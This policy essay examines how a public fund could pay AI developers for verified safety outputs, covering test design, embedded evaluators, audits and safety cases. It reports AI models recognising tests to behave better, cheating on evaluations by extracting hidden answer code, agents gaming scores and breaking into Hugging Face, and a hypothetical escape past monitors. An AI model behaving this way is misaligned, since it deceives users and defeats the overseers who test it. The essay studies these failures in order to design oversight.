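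Measured performance is closer to what the public wants, but every measurement has a margin of error. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent tests. Its true failure rate could still be 0.3%, since a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000. If people use it ten million times a day in similar situations, that would be 30,000 failures a day. A thousand tests can show that a failure rate has fallen from 20% to 10%, which may deserve a reward, but they can't show that a dangerous behaviour never happens.

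A reward for avoiding serious harm would mostly pay for luck, because a careless developer, like a neglected network, could go years without a serious accident and collect the same reward as a careful one. It would also give developers a reason to hide accidents. Making developers refund the reward after serious harm wouldn't work either, because the harm could cost far more than the fund had paid. Ofgem had similar doubts about paying for safety and left it to legal enforcement.

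### Four sample outputs

The outputs below are illustrative, including all the amounts and targets. No government has adopted them.

| Output | Measure | Verifier | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment of a new model | A team completes an agreed list of tests before employees use the model for practical work | An evaluator that the fund chooses and pays | The developer returns the funding if it prevents or delays the assessment |
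| Monitoring of AI agents inside the company | The developer detects and stops 95% of planted rule-breaking within 30 minutes | An outside team that plants 200 attempts without warning | The developer returns the system's cost if it doesn't install it, and part of the cost if it clearly misses the target |
| Fewer deceptive answers | The model's failure rate on hidden tests, starting from 20%, with no significant loss of ability | A government institute that writes new tests for each round | The developer earns $1m for each percentage point below 20%, up to $10m, with half held back until a second test a year later |
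| Prompt disclosure of serious incidents | Time between discovering an incident and reporting it to the regulator | An auditor who can read internal logs and interview staff privately | No payment, but legal penalties for late or concealed reports |

(AI agents are models that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by running programs or using websites.)

The monitoring output uses planted rule-breaking because a developer could meet a target for answering alerts by making its monitor less sensitive. If the outside team secretly runs an agent that tries to reach a forbidden website, the monitor has to detect it and the staff have to act. A result of 190 out of 200 is consistent with a true rate between about 91% and 97%, so the fund shouldn't demand money back from a developer that scores 94%.

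Rewarding developers for disclosing incidents, rather than for having none, gives the regulator evidence about dangers nobody had thought to test for. A developer that has an accident also still has a reason to report it.

### Why a better score may not mean a safer model

The output for deceptive answers is the most vulnerable to faulty tests, partly because a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, reported that test recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run.

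Suppose a model would deceive users 20% of the time, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, its measured failure rate is 19.6%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate falls to 15.9%. The developer would earn an extra $3.7m, even though the model deceives real users as often as before.

An evaluator can look for signs that the model has recognised a test in its written reasoning, if the developer provides it. This helps only if the model writes down what it has noticed. In an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that the model reasoned extensively about the test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was easy to see. It said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less visibly, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A reward for fewer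 visible failures would therefore pay for better concealment as well as better behaviour.

METR also tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete 50% of the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating.

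| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considered none of these estimates robust. They measure ability, but a safety test would also need a rule for scoring cheating. If payment depended on the score, the fund would have to write that rule before knowing how a model might cheat, and its choice of rule could affect the score more than any change in the model.

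The tests may also be faulty. In July 2026, OpenAI audited a coding benchmark (a standard set of test problems) and judged about 30% of the problems to be broken. If the broken problems rejected correct answers, even a perfect programmer would score only about 70%. A developer that wanted a higher score would have to train its model to produce the wrong answers that the test accepts.

Targets can become outdated within months. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well models handle unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and the best score published by the ARC Prize Foundation rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. Safety scores may not change as quickly, but a fund that fixed its targets for five years could almost immediately repeat the fault in Ofgem's power-cut targets.

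New abilities can also produce failures that existing tests don't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such failures in a model that works on long tasks. Pre-release tests had missed them, and they appeared only when employees began to use the model. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. Under an output scheme, the developer could have collected a reward for passing the old tests while its staff were discovering the new failures.

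### When hidden tests worked

Measured performance looks more promising for failures that researchers can define clearly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, revealing private information and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each kind, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to train a small open-weight model, testing the results and trying again.

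Each agent tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement it had achieved:

*share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)*

They combined the shares using a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the appropriate root. Suppose a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third. An ordinary average gives 60%, but the geometric mean is zero. If a method closes half the gap on all three benchmarks, its geometric mean is 50%. The agent couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest result. A fund could use the same formula to stop developers from neglecting the harder parts of an output.

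The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark completely hidden, using the computer's operating system to block access. They rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following. A separate AI monitor read the code before each training run, and the agents had to describe their method before they saw its result.

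The improvements carried over to cases the agents had not trained for:

- On the hidden benchmarks, the highest-ranked method beat the original model for all ten failures.
- The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.
- In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the trained models did better for almost every failure and length of conversation.

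The conversations are the cleanest test, because Chen and colleagues had used the hidden benchmarks to choose which leading methods to test further. They also found that the result of training against only one benchmark did not carry over. A fund should therefore use several tests for each output and keep at least one hidden.

Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. If each score has a random error of about three points, the best of ten scores for the same model will be four to five points too high on average. At $1m a point, that is worth more than $4m. A fund could prevent this by allowing one scored attempt per round or by averaging the scores from all attempts.

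The experiment also shows that a fund could badly misjudge costs. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the computers that trained the model. A $10m reward would be far too generous if a developer could get the same improvement that cheaply. But these were small models, and a frontier developer would have to make the change work alongside the rest of its training.

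Chen and colleagues made an early attempt at something closer to that. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% in simulated conversations covering the ten failures. The released model, after Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. The simulated conversations also guided the search for training data, so they were not an independent test of the result.

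The main results are good evidence that developers can reduce specified failures and that hidden tests can detect the improvement, but weaker evidence about safety in ordinary use. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Two of the three researchers were working at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme.

Much of the research that matters most has no benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that research on keeping AI under human control includes many vague tasks that people find hard to check. Automated researchers could produce work that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer might then trust a dangerous model. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is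 this hard to check, so a fund should pay for that research with grants.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm while the company is still developing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo says that testing the finished model could not have caught this.

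An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine training, internal use and safety procedures. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) said the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers and office space. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public.

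The first results came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

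This is still better than the terms of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, which gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work covertly against OpenAI and that its monitors would detect a model planning to do so. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

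Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends testing specific claims. This suits an output scheme, because the evaluator has to say whether the evidence supports each claim. But if the developer chooses the claims, it can choose ones it expects to pass, so a fund would need to set at least some of them itself.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

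Staff may also be afraid to talk to auditors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, employees who fear dismissal will be less useful to an auditor checking whether a company has reported all its incidents.

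### Auditors and government institutes

Illinois will require outside audits from 1 January 2028 under Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed on 7 July 2026. The requirement applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500m, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

California and New York already had laws that made frontier developers publish safety information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither state required independent audits. California passed further AI laws in September, so this may no longer be true of California.

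The Illinois audit concerns work done. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the law on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026). Wilson Sonsini says the report must address whether the company "substantially complied", and that the auditor can see unredacted versions of what the company publishes. A developer that narrowly misses a demanding standard it set itself could therefore fail, even though it could have passed by promising little and doing it.

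The auditor must also have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). AI auditors are still working out such standards, which accountants have had decades to develop for company finances. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint body for safety standards by early 2027. A body run by the developers could produce workable standards quickly, but it would be setting the rules for its own members' audits.

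The financial penalties are small for the largest companies. A first violation of the Illinois law can cost up to $1m and later ones up to $3m. At its October run rate, Anthropic takes in $1m about every six and a half minutes. The published audit report may influence a developer more than the fine. Ofgem similarly relied on publication when it didn't trust an output enough to attach money to it.

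Government institutes would be more independent of the developers. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, both test frontier models, and a government could let them hold a set of secret tests for an output scheme, but they may lack the capacity. Transformer's April 2026 article *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* criticises official testing in its title, and CAISI was due to get a new director at the time. Before an institute could decide who receives $10m, it would need enough staff to finish its tests on time and defend the results if a developer challenged them.

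### Safety cases before training continues

A regulator could also make further training depend on a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Industries where failures can kill people have used safety cases for many years. The developer has to explain why its evidence supports the conclusion, so a reviewer can look for gaps that would not be visible in a list of test scores.

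For example, a developer might argue that a model can't escape during training because it has no internet access, a monitor would notice an attempt, and staff could stop it in time. A reviewer could ask whether one software bug could both give the model internet access and disable the monitor. If so, the two protections are less independent than the argument assumes.

On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development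 or use. OpenAI's own safety advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The process is still internal, although Apollo and the other outside assessors will provide some of the evidence.

OpenAI has since proposed that all companies prove they have adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of ability. It would set those levels partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

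Developers don't need to be paid to produce a safety case if they can't proceed without an approved one. Stopping a training run for a month could cost a developer far more than missing a $10m payment. The developer therefore has equally strong reasons to produce the safety case and to pressure whoever reviews it, so the reviewer should be outside the company and have the legal power to reject it.

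### Who pays the verifier

The developers usually choose their evaluators, and sometimes pay them. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluations, while nonprofits in planned pilots would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has argued that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses.

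In Illinois, the developer will hire and pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The auditor can't have any other financial interest in the developer either. These rules prevent the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

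Donations avoid that problem, and METR raised about $71m in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But donors can change their priorities, and a charity that relies on a company for access may still hesitate to offend it.

The industry levy described earlier could pay evaluators without giving any one developer control over the money. At Anthropic's October run rate, a 0.5% levy on that company alone would raise more than five times METR's $71m in a year. Staff would be harder to find than money, since METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six people each. The fund would also need a legal right to choose the evaluators and send them into the companies, or developers would still decide who could inspect their work.
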